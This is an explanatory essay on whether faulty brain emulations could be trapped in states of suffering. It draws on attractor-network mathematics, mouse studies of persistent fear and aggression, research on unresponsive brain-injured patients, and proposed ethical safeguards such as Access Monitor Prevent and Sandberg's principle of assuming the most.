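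People with Parkinson's disease slowly lose the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits. By the time they have trouble moving, they have typically lost from a third to more than half of the cells in the affected region. The surviving cells and their targets seem to compensate over several years. An emulation missing the same cells would have the whole loss from the start, and it could compensate only if its neurons could adjust.

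### Circuits that crash

Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, note that damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic when the same total amount of damage to one side has little or no effect. They found the same difference in a simulated attractor network. An emulation might therefore tolerate losing many neurons on one side but fail after losing the same number across both sides.

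Crab circuits can tolerate large changes in temperature and acidity, then fail suddenly. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes how the pyloric rhythm speeds up in warmer water while its neurons keep firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) reports that the rhythm stayed regular over a range of about 30°C in two species, became intermittent near the hot and cold limits, and stopped beyond them. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019) reports that when researchers warmed living crabs from 11°C to 28°C, their hearts beat faster, became irregular and then "crashed", but recovered when the temperature fell again. Crab circuits also generally keep their rhythm from about pH 6.1 to 8.8, a very wide range for living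 tissue, and fail outside it.

When these circuits failed, they fired irregularly, paused or stopped. None switched to a different organised behaviour, so their failures were closer to silence than to distress. But the ganglion that contains the pyloric circuit has only about 30 neurons and can produce few other patterns, while a human brain can produce many.

The critical temperature also varied from crab to crab. Similarly, two emulations could pass the same tests even though one was much closer to failure. According to *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* (2022), another stomach rhythm was much less robust when researchers heated only the ganglion that generates it and not the ganglia that send it signals. An accurately emulated circuit could therefore be fragile because the signals it received from the rest of the emulation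 were wrong.

### Two attractors and a 1% error

Khona and Fiete (2021) explain in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that an attractor other than complete inactivity needs strong positive feedback, so that active neurons keep each other active. How much an error matters depends on the kind of attractor the feedback produces.

Take a single unit with activity x, which excites itself with strength w:

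τ dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx)

Here τ is the time the activity takes to fade without feedback, and tanh is an S-shaped function that always lies between −1 and 1. The unit comes to rest when x = tanh(wx). If w is 2, the unit has stable states at 0.9575 and −0.9575. Any positive starting value leads to the upper state and any negative one to the lower. If an error strengthens the connection by 1%, raising w to 2.02, the upper state moves to 0.9594, a change of only 0.2%.

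Now suppose that the unit has to remember a quantity that can take any value, such as the direction of a landmark or perhaps the intensity of a fear. The S-shaped function would pull every value to one of two states, so the unit needs a straight-line response instead:

τ dx/dt = −x + wx

The solution is x(t) = x(0) × e^((w − 1)t/τ). Like the fly's simulated compass, the unit can hold any value steady only if the feedback exactly cancels the fading, which happens when w is 1. If τ is 10 milliseconds, the memory falls to 37% of its initial value in one second when w is 0.99, and grows to 2.7 times that value when w is 1.01.

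Such a failure is partial. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi et al., 2024) shows that almost any change destroys a perfect graded memory, but that a small change usually leaves a "ghost" of it, a set of states along which the activity drifts slowly. In one example, two neurons inhibit each other, and when the inhibition has exactly the right strength, they can hold any balance of activity between them. If the inhibition is slightly too weak, the balance drifts to the middle, and if it is slightly too strong, one neuron gradually silences the other. If a brain stored the intensity of fear this way, inhibition that was too weak would make every fear moderate, while inhibition that was too strong would turn it into either terror or no fear at all.

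### How a normal state disappears

An error can shrink the basin of a normal state long before it changes the state itself. We can see this in the earlier unit with two stable states, calling the upper one "calm" and the lower one "distress" purely as labels. If an error adds a constant false input b, the unit rests when x = tanh(2x + b).

| False input b | Calm state | Edge of its basin | Share of starting points that lead to distress | Time to recover from a small disturbance |
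|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 50% | 1.2τ |
| −0.25 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 63% | 1.4τ |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 79% | 3.5τ |
| −0.54 | None | None | 100% | n/a |

As the false input b goes from 0 to −0.5, the disturbance needed to push the unit into distress falls from 0.96 to 0.22. The calm state moves only from 0.96 to 0.80, so operators who checked the unit's usual activity might think it was nearly normal. A little more false input removes the calm state completely, and the unit ends up at −0.99 wherever it starts.

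Correcting the error doesn't move the unit out of the distress state, because that state is still stable when b returns to 0. Only an input above about +0.53 would do so. Operators who repaired a fault in an emulation might therefore leave the emulation in the state the fault had caused, unless they also restarted it.

The mathematics does not make distress more likely than calm, however. A false input with the opposite sign would remove the distress state and leave the unit permanently calm. Whether real errors would tend to push in one direction depends on the brain. The smoke-detector principle implies that fear is easy to set off, but it gives no reason to expect fear to last.

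### A mouse's fear after the rat has gone

Fear outlasts its cause for a while, and researchers have found some of the neurons responsible. Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-specific hypothalamic encoding of a persistent defensive state*, recorded from cells in the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, an area mice need to defend themselves against predators. They showed each mouse an anaesthetised rat for 10 seconds. The cells became active at once and stayed active for more than a minute after the rat was gone. A toy rat had a weaker and briefer effect. In a separate test, mice that saw a caged rat for 15 seconds stayed close to the walls of their enclosure for minutes afterwards, which is a sign of anxiety. When the researchers silenced the cells just after removing the rat, the mice returned to normal sooner, which shows that the continuing activity was helping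 to maintain the behaviour.

These cells probably do more than trigger escape movements. In *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015) activated them artificially and found that the resulting behaviour had several features of an emotion, including persistence and negative valence. They inferred the valence from behaviour, so the result doesn't show what the mice felt.

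In a healthy mouse, the activity persists but fades. Its time constant was about 27 seconds, so if the decay was exponential, about 11% remained after a minute and about 1% after two. The response also weakened when the mice met the rat repeatedly.

Whether an error could make the fear permanent depends on how the cells stay active. In the graded memory above, activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w) when w is below 1. A time constant of 27 seconds could come from fairly fast signals with strong feedback, such as τ = 1 second and w = 0.963. Raising w by only 4% would then stop the fear from ever fading. It could also come from slow signals with weak feedback, such as τ = 20 seconds and w = 0.25, and the feedback would then have to become four times as strong to have the same effect. Kennedy and colleagues found that their recordings fitted models with both feedback and slow excitation,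 and one of the two best models had synapses with a time constant of 20 seconds. Their models were more complicated than this equation, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a moderate error might not be enough to make a mouse's fear permanent.

### Anger, mating and slow chemicals

Activity in a neighbouring part of the same hypothalamic area more closely resembles a graded memory. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, analysed recordings from male mice that met another male. They fitted a model that summarised the cells' activity in seven or eight dimensions. Activity along most dimensions faded quickly, but along one it faded with an estimated time constant of more than 100 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along that dimension averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while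 it mounted him to show dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked him.

Activity stayed high between attacks and declined over tens of seconds after the intruder was gone. When a second intruder arrived, the cells' activity changed abruptly, then returned to nearly the same point on the line. Among 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more time attacking.

Nair and colleagues acknowledged that a proper test would require disturbing the cells directly. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues did this in mice with their heads held still (*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, 2024). When pulses of stimulation pushed activity along the line, their effects added up, and the activity stayed at its new level for some time. Activity pushed in another direction quickly returned to the line. A brief false signal in an emulation could therefore have a lasting effect if it pushed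 activity along such a line, and almost none otherwise.

Lasting anger isn't the same as distress, since male mice will work for the chance to fight. Nair and colleagues also found a similar line attractor during mating, involving mostly different cells. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found one in female mice too, but only during the receptive stages of their reproductive cycle. Brains evidently use such dynamics for states animals seek as well as states they avoid. If an error can prolong fear, it can presumably prolong sexual arousal too.

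The anger also depends on slow chemical signals. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, disabled the cells' receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two small signalling proteins known as neuropeptides. The line attractor disappeared and the mice became less aggressive. An emulation without neuropeptides, such as one built by the fly models' simple recipe, might have fits of rage that end almost immediately. To hold a state for 100 seconds using only signals that last 10 milliseconds, it would need feedback within 0.01% of the correct strength, which its builders would be very unlikely to achieve by accident.

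Leaving out neuropeptides could instead prolong other states. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (2023) reports that worms flee during an electric shock and keep fleeing for some time afterwards. Neuropeptides shorten this response, so a worm emulation that lacked them might flee for longer than a real worm.

The body also affects how long emotional states last. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes an experiment in which hungry mice entered the aggressive state faster and left it more slowly, while starving mice lost the line attractor. Wrong hunger signals from a simulated body could therefore create or remove a lasting emotional state in an accurately emulated brain.

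All of these mouse studies involve David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech. Nobody yet knows whether human emotions work this way, and *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) says only that such states "may contribute to emotional feelings in humans". The models also describe small groups of cells, and *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* notes that researchers have generally applied them to parts of an emotion circuit, not to a whole brain. A state that persists in the hypothalamus might not persist if other brain regions were failing.

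### Depression as a stable state

States that last for minutes are much less worrying than states that last for months. Anderson suggested to The Transmitter that depression might be neural activity "stuck" in a valley. Psychologists have explored a similar idea using people's reports of their moods. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* (2016) describes a mental disorder as a network of problems that affect each other. Poor sleep, for example, could cause fatigue and worry, which would make sleep worse. On this view, the network could switch abruptly between a healthy and a disordered state.

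If depression is a second stable state, there should be warning signs before someone enters it. In the table above, the unit took almost three times as long to recover from a small disturbance when its calm state was about to disappear, an effect called critical slowing down. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* (2021) gives the example of hopelessness, which normally rises and soon falls, but should fall more slowly as a person approaches a tipping point. Each rating of the person's mood should then be closer to the previous one, and the ratings should vary more overall.

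In 2014, Ingrid van de Leemput and colleagues looked for these signs in the moods that several hundred healthy and depressed people had recorded during their daily lives. Healthy people with stronger signs were more likely to become more depressed later, and depressed people with stronger signs were more likely to recover. The researchers concluded that mood may have alternative stable states.

Elisabeth Bos and Peter de Jonge replied in the same journal that the idea still needed empirical proof. A major problem is that the study compared different people, whereas the theory is about changes within one person. People with unpredictable lives might have more variable moods and also be more likely to become depressed, even if there were no tipping point. Later researchers have followed individuals for longer. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* (2022)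 describes a person who rated their mood several times a day for almost eight months and showed critical slowing down before a relapse. It extends the analysis to 134 young adults, but calls the approach "still in its infancy". *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* (2023), written by the organisers of a large study that aims to predict depression, says it "remains to be seen" which warning signs work.

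Even if depression is a stable state, it may require a brain that works fairly well. If brooding, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people help maintain it, an emulation without memories or a social life might not stay depressed for the usual reasons. But an accurate emulation of someone with depression could inherit it. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (2022) looks for the same warning signs before mania. Mania can be euphoric, so a lasting abnormal mood needn't be unpleasant.

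### Sleep, coma and seizure

A failing brain can end up in many states other than distress. Khona and Fiete note that networks dominated by inhibition can have complete inactivity as their only attractor, while large networks with strong, asymmetric connections tend to oscillate or become chaotic. An emulation with badly scrambled wiring would probably fall silent, oscillate or become chaotic rather than sustain fear, which requires feedback among particular cells.

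Most seizures end by themselves within a few minutes, and a period of reduced activity and confusion usually follows. Some continue for hours unless doctors intervene. Sleep is a more stable state. Cells that promote sleep and cells that promote waking inhibit each other, so the brain spends little time between the two states. People with narcolepsy have lost most of a small population of cells that stabilises this switch, so they fall asleep suddenly during the day and wake often at night. Losing a cell type can therefore make a brain change state too easily instead of trapping it in one.

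The closest real parallels to a failing emulation are disturbances that affect the whole brain. People whose livers stop clearing toxins from the blood may be anxious or euphoric at first, then become lethargic and confused, and finally fall into a coma. Severe cold makes people confused and then unconscious. Overheating can make them agitated and delirious, and can cause seizures before coma. Distress is common as these conditions worsen, but the final state is unconsciousness.

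This is good evidence against the idea that brains generally settle into distress as they fail, but it is less reassuring about an emulation with a fixed error. A patient with liver failure usually gets worse or receives treatment, whereas a constant bias in a program stays the same. An emulation whose bias corresponded to the anxious stage could stay there for as long as it ran. The error would maintain the distress even if a healthy brain would not settle into it.

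### The size of the basin

Even if brains have a stable state of distress, errors might rarely lead to it. Suppose that, in every hour, a faulty emulation has a 1% chance of entering permanent distress and a 10% chance of entering a permanent coma. It will end up in distress only about one time in 11. If the two chances were reversed, it would end up in distress about ten times in 11. These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on how large a range of brain states leads to each outcome and on how the errors change the emulation's state.

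The starting state also matters because, as Khona and Fiete point out, it determines which attractor a system reaches when it has several. The scan doesn't record activity, so an emulation's builders would have to choose the initial activity. If they chose badly, even an accurate emulation might settle into an abnormal state.

Heart surgery provides some reassurance. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient below 20°C and stop the circulation, and electrical activity in the cortex ceases for perhaps half an hour. Most patients wake with their memories and personality intact, although some are delirious for a while. A healthy brain that restarts from almost no activity therefore usually returns to normal. However, these patients warm up gradually under anaesthetic, and they have working bodies and mostly undamaged brains.

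Nobody appears to have measured the basin of a state of distress in any animal. Researchers could begin as they did in the stimulation experiments in mice, by pushing activity in a chosen direction and recording whether it returns. But brain activity can be pushed in an enormous number of directions, and an error would change the basin as well as move the activity inside it. A simulation would be easier to study. Researchers could start a model of a mouse's brain from thousands of different states, with and without known errors, and count how often it settled into the activity that real mice show after seeing a rat.

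## Whether a silent emulation can be presumed free of suffering

Even if such simulations showed that errors rarely lead to lasting fear, the operators of a particular emulation would still have to judge whether it was suffering. If it never moved or spoke, they might conclude that it felt nothing. Research on people with severe brain injuries suggests that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

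### Patients who respond only in their brains

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Examiners gave each patient simple commands at the bedside. Within a week, researchers also asked the patient to do something such as imagine playing tennis, and looked for the matching brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) showed the matching brain activity.

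Some of the 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Based on the published percentages, about 140 were in a coma or a vegetative state, and about 28 of those (20%) responded.

A negative result on the brain test means much less than a positive one. Among the 112 patients who did follow commands or speak at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed it. If the test also missed 62% of the unresponsive patients who could understand and obey, and never gave a false positive, the true share of such patients would be

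0.25 / 0.38 ≈ 65%

This calculation is rough because the two groups had different injuries, the patients weren't a random sample, and the share who responded ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. But individual cases also show that the test can miss people. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a woman who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

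The test is also a poor guide to pain. Passing it takes language, memory and several minutes of concentration, and pain presumably needs none of these. An emulation's operators could give it the same test and also read the activity of every neuron, which no hospital can do with a patient. But any emulated fly would fail the test, and so would an emulation with broken hearing.

A lack of output should therefore change the operators' estimate only slightly. Suppose they start by thinking that a faulty emulation has a 2% chance of being in severe distress. Suppose also that half of the distressed emulations would give no output, compared with 95% of the others. After seeing no output, they should put the chance at

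(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

The risk of suffering has roughly halved. But if the software broke the motor pathway in every emulation, silence would be no evidence of whether an emulation was suffering, because it would be silent whatever it felt.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Lifelike output can be just as misleading. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a model of the fly's brain controlling a simulated body. Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team published a "digital sphinx" with the simulated body of a fly and the connectome of a nematode worm. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's roughly 300 neurons, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the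 activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the six legs that made the body walk.

No worm has legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectomes at Janelia, told The Transmitter that almost any random network might produce a walking fly if researchers connected it to the body this way. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". The sphinx's walk is no evidence about what, if anything, a worm or a fly feels.

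The same problem could affect an emulation of a person. If its speech pathways didn't work, its builders might train an interface to turn its brain activity into sentences. The interface could learn to produce fluent, cheerful English, or complaints, from activity that had nothing to do with either. A useful control, which the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests for fly models, is to repeat the training with random wiring. If the scrambled emulation also said it was happy, the original's statement would be worthless as evidence.

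Companies might not want to run that control. Bradley and Saad point out that the makers of their imaginary emulation, Emma, have little commercial reason to prevent her suffering but a strong one to prevent her from appearing to suffer. If someone tuned an emulation until it stopped screaming, they may have repaired its pain system or only removed its ability to scream.

### Access Monitor Prevent

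If an emulation's output is unreliable, operators need a way to infer what it feels from what happens inside it. Bradley and Saad had earlier proposed a strategy for this, called Access Monitor Prevent. It would apply to any digital system advanced enough to be a serious candidate for consciousness.

The first step, access, restricts which systems anyone may create. A system qualifies only if a series of small replacements could turn it into a normally functioning human while preserving its functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causes and effects that determines what it can do. The replacements must be physically possible, but nobody has to carry them out. "Normally functioning" means a conscious, rational adult who has no cognitive impairment or psychiatric disorder and isn't under the influence of drugs or brain implants.

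This condition relies on the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. Imagine someone looking at a red apple while surgeons gradually replace their neurons with chips that do exactly the same job. Suppose the finished silicon brain would see green where the person saw red. Then two neighbouring stages of the replacement must produce noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install both versions of the part that differs, with a switch between them. Each time they flipped the switch, the apple would change colour for the subject. But both versions affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the subject would keep insisting that nothing had changed. Bradley and Saad find it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about their own experience, and conclude that the silicon brain, if it is conscious at all, has experiences much like the original's.

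The argument can be adapted to pain. Neighbouring stages may differ by at most a tenth of the system, so the shortest series has ten steps. If the person is comfortable and the silicon brain would be in pain at 10 out of 10, at least one of those ten steps must raise the pain by a full point or more. Switching the subject back and forth across that step would make the pain come and go, and the subject would never notice. A critic could reply that people overlook faint pains, so the argument is better at ruling out agony in an accurate emulation than mild discomfort.

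The second step is to monitor the system's internal states as it runs. The third is to prevent it from entering any state that marks suffering in humans, as identified from people's reports, their behaviour and neuroscience. Operators could do this by keeping painful stimuli away from the system or by changing how it processes them. They couldn't simply delete its pain system, because the result would no longer correspond to a normally functioning human. Bradley and Saad do discuss loosening the rules to allow some such changes. They prefer a stricter version of the third step, which would admit only states that clearly mark the absence of suffering. This version would also exclude unfamiliar states that have no known marker either way.

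Brain emulation suits this strategy better than other routes to advanced AI do, because its builders deliberately copy a human's functional organisation. Most other AI systems would fail at the strategy's first step.

### Emulations that fail the first step

Not every faulty emulation would fail, because an emulation only has to match some possible healthy person, not necessarily the one whose brain the builders scanned. An emulation with a few thousand misplaced synapses would be a poor copy of the original person but may closely match someone slightly different. Random errors that average out could therefore leave an emulation working like a healthy brain, even if they destroyed some of the original person's memories.

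An emulation with all its inhibition 10% too weak would be much less likely to qualify. Healthy people may differ that much in the strength of their inhibition, but their brains have had a lifetime to adjust. The nearest human match might be someone in alcohol withdrawal, whom the definition of normal functioning excludes. Under the strategy, nobody is allowed to create such an emulation. But it could be in agony, mildly restless or unconscious, and the strategy gives no way to find out which.

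Bradley and Saad suggest admitting some people who aren't normally functioning, provided others can know what those people experience. They meant this to allow emulations with unusual abilities, but it could help with faults too. If an emulation's fault closely matched a stroke or a drug's effects, patients could describe what it was like. This wouldn't work for an emulation that resembled a patient in a coma, because nobody knows what that patient feels, if anything. It also wouldn't work for the many faults that have no human counterpart, such as one class of inhibitory cells becoming excitatory throughout the brain.

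Another difficulty is that operators would need to establish that an emulation qualified before they ran it, using only theory and experiments on parts. Yet builders often discover a model's faults by running it. They would know least about a new emulation's errors at its first run, which is when the strategy most depends on that knowledge. In Emma's case, Bradley and Saad doubt that any feasible training could make her useful without putting her through millions of subjective years of abnormal states.

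### Assuming the most

Sandberg's principle of assuming the most is simpler because it doesn't require anyone to work out what an emulation feels. Under it, researchers treat every emulation as if it might have "the same mental properties" as the brain it copies, a phrase quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* An experiment on an emulated mouse would then need the same justification as one on a real mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulated human in pain would matter as much as a real human in pain.

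Doctors face a similar choice. In 1994 an American medical task force described patients in a persistent vegetative state as "unaware and insensate". Hawkins now argues that doctors should presume unresponsive patients are conscious and seriously consider pain relief for all of them, including those who fail the brain test. She reasons that ignoring a conscious person's pain is worse than treating an unconscious person needlessly, though she accepts that painkillers and sedatives can make patients less alert and interfere with rehabilitation.

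The analogy is weaker for emulations because every unresponsive patient has a human brain that used to be conscious, whereas a computer model may never have had any experiences. Sandberg's rule also seems to overstate the status of crude models. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant designed for studying consciousness, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, and it would be odd to give it the same protection as a baby. Someone could reply that the rule covers only emulations and that CyberChild was never one. But then researchers need to decide how accurate a model must be before the rule applies, and the rule was attractive because it avoided that question.

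Sandberg had a reason to worry about small models. CyberChild had few neurons, but its many regions formed a fairly complicated network, so in one respect it resembled a whole animal more than some much larger simulations did. Sandberg has said he mainly wants modellers to be honest about their uncertainty instead of assuming that a simulation can't feel anything.

The rule could also make operators too optimistic about faulty emulations. Treating an emulated mouse exactly like a real one means giving it a warm nest, company and a painkiller before surgery. None of this would help if an error had left the emulation's pain circuits permanently active. Reading "mental properties" as capacities is safer, because the operators then assume that the emulation can suffer as a mouse can, without assuming that what comforts a mouse will comfort it.

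Following the rule for human emulations could take a lot of resources. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if it is wrong to switch off a damaged emulation, many emulation "patients" could use up resources without any realistic hope of a cure.

### Twenty cases in a thousand runs

Operators can instead weigh the chance of suffering against how bad it would be. Suppose that each run of a faulty emulation has a 95% chance of silence, a 3% chance of some bearable experience and a 2% chance of severe suffering. Anyone who had to guess the result of a single run should guess silence. But in 1,000 runs, the expected number of cases of severe suffering is

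1,000 × 0.02 = 20

The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that the expected amount of suffering can be large even if a silent emulation probably feels nothing.

The number 20 is an average, so it doesn't show whether the runs have separate errors, as they would if each came from a new scan, or are all copies of one model with one fault. The difference is important, and the second case is more likely because software is easy to copy.

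| | Separate errors in each run | One fault shared by all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of no cases at all | About 1 in 600 million | 98% |
| Cases if things go badly | About 30 | 1,000 |

If all the runs share a fault, operators who discovered distress in the first run could prevent it in the other 999, but if the errors are separate, they would have to check every run.

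Researchers might try to measure the risk by running the emulation many times and looking for signs of distress. Even with a perfect test and errors that were independent between runs, they would need about 150 runs without a single case to be 95% confident that the true rate of severe suffering was below 2%. With a test that caught only 38% of cases, they would need about 390 runs with no detected case. If the true rate was 2%, those 390 runs would include about eight cases of severe suffering.

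Whether a run is worth the risk depends on what it achieves. If p is the chance of severe suffering, H the harm of one case and B the benefit of a run, a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours running only if

p < B / H

For example, if one case of suffering does 1,000 times as much harm as a typical run does good, p must be below 0.1%, and the emulation above is 20 times too risky. A crude model with a one-in-a-million chance of suffering would be acceptable, so this approach avoids giving CyberChild the status of a baby. But nobody knows p to within a factor of 20, or even 1,000. Many people would also deny that a benefit to researchers could justify severe suffering in somebody who never agreed to it.

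### Safeguards and what they assume

According to Chomanski's summary, philosophers have proposed remedies ranging from a ban on artificial consciousness research to fairly modest precautions. Builders who went ahead could take several precautions, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on an emulation for this purpose.

Starting with small animals makes sense if a worm or a fly suffers less than a human does, or not at all. It also assumes that lessons from small brains apply to large ones. Lessons about software bugs may apply, but lessons about pain are less likely to, because fly and human brains are organised very differently. Small emulations also need little computing power, so researchers may run millions of them, and even a tiny risk of suffering per run could add up. In Bradley and Saad's story, a company successfully emulates flies, mice and monkeys, but its first human emulation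 is incoherent.

Testing parts separately assumes that a part can't suffer by itself. This is plausible for a patch of visual cortex. It is less clear for the brainstem and hypothalamus, since cats without a cortex still showed rage and scientists disagree about whether the cats felt it. Builders could reduce the risk by keeping the pain and fear circuits switched off while testing everything else. But some faults appear only when the parts are connected, as when an accurate circuit receives wrong signals from its neighbours.

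Checking inhibition before running an emulation at full activity could catch one of the most dangerous systematic errors early. Operators would start with weak input, measure how often the neurons fired, and increase the input only if the rate was correct. In Brunel's simple network model, inhibition that is 10% too weak doubles the firing rate whether the correct rate is 40 spikes a second or 4, so operators could detect the fault at a tenth of normal activity. They would need to know the correct rate for each type of cell, which requires recordings from living brains. An average over the whole brain could look normal while one region fired far too much.

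Limiting activity in affective circuits requires knowing which circuits make experience unpleasant and which relieve it. If the program held neurons at the maximum permitted rate once they reached it, the limit would itself be a structured error, and the emulation might stay just below it in continuous pain. Pausing the whole emulation when activity reached the limit would be safer.

Stopping runs early reduces the amount of suffering even if operators can't detect it. If every run in the example lasted an hour, the 20 expected cases would amount to 20 hours of severe suffering, but one-minute runs would reduce that to 20 minutes. The total would return to 20 hours if the operators then did 60 times as many runs. Hallucinations or pain that took days to develop also wouldn't appear in short runs, so the first long run would still be risky.

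Stopping an emulation could itself be a harm. Bradley and Saad argue that deleting copies of Emma plausibly destroys many distinct people, including copies from the early stages when she is no threat. Saving the copies would avoid destroying them, but somebody would later have to decide whether to run them again, repair them or store them forever. This objection is weaker for an emulation that has never had a coherent thought, and continuing to run one that might be in agony is hard to defend. Pausing it and saving its state would end any suffering for the time being and let the operators look for the fault.

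Operators could also start the emulation under simulated anaesthesia and reduce the dose gradually, much as heart surgeons keep patients anaesthetised during rewarming. At each stage, they could send a pulse through the simulated cortex and measure how complex the response was. A rise towards waking levels would suggest that the emulation might be becoming conscious, even if it produced no output. This precaution is an inference from medicine. It would work only if the builders had correctly emulated the receptors on which the anaesthetic acts, because an error there could leave the emulation paralysed and awake.
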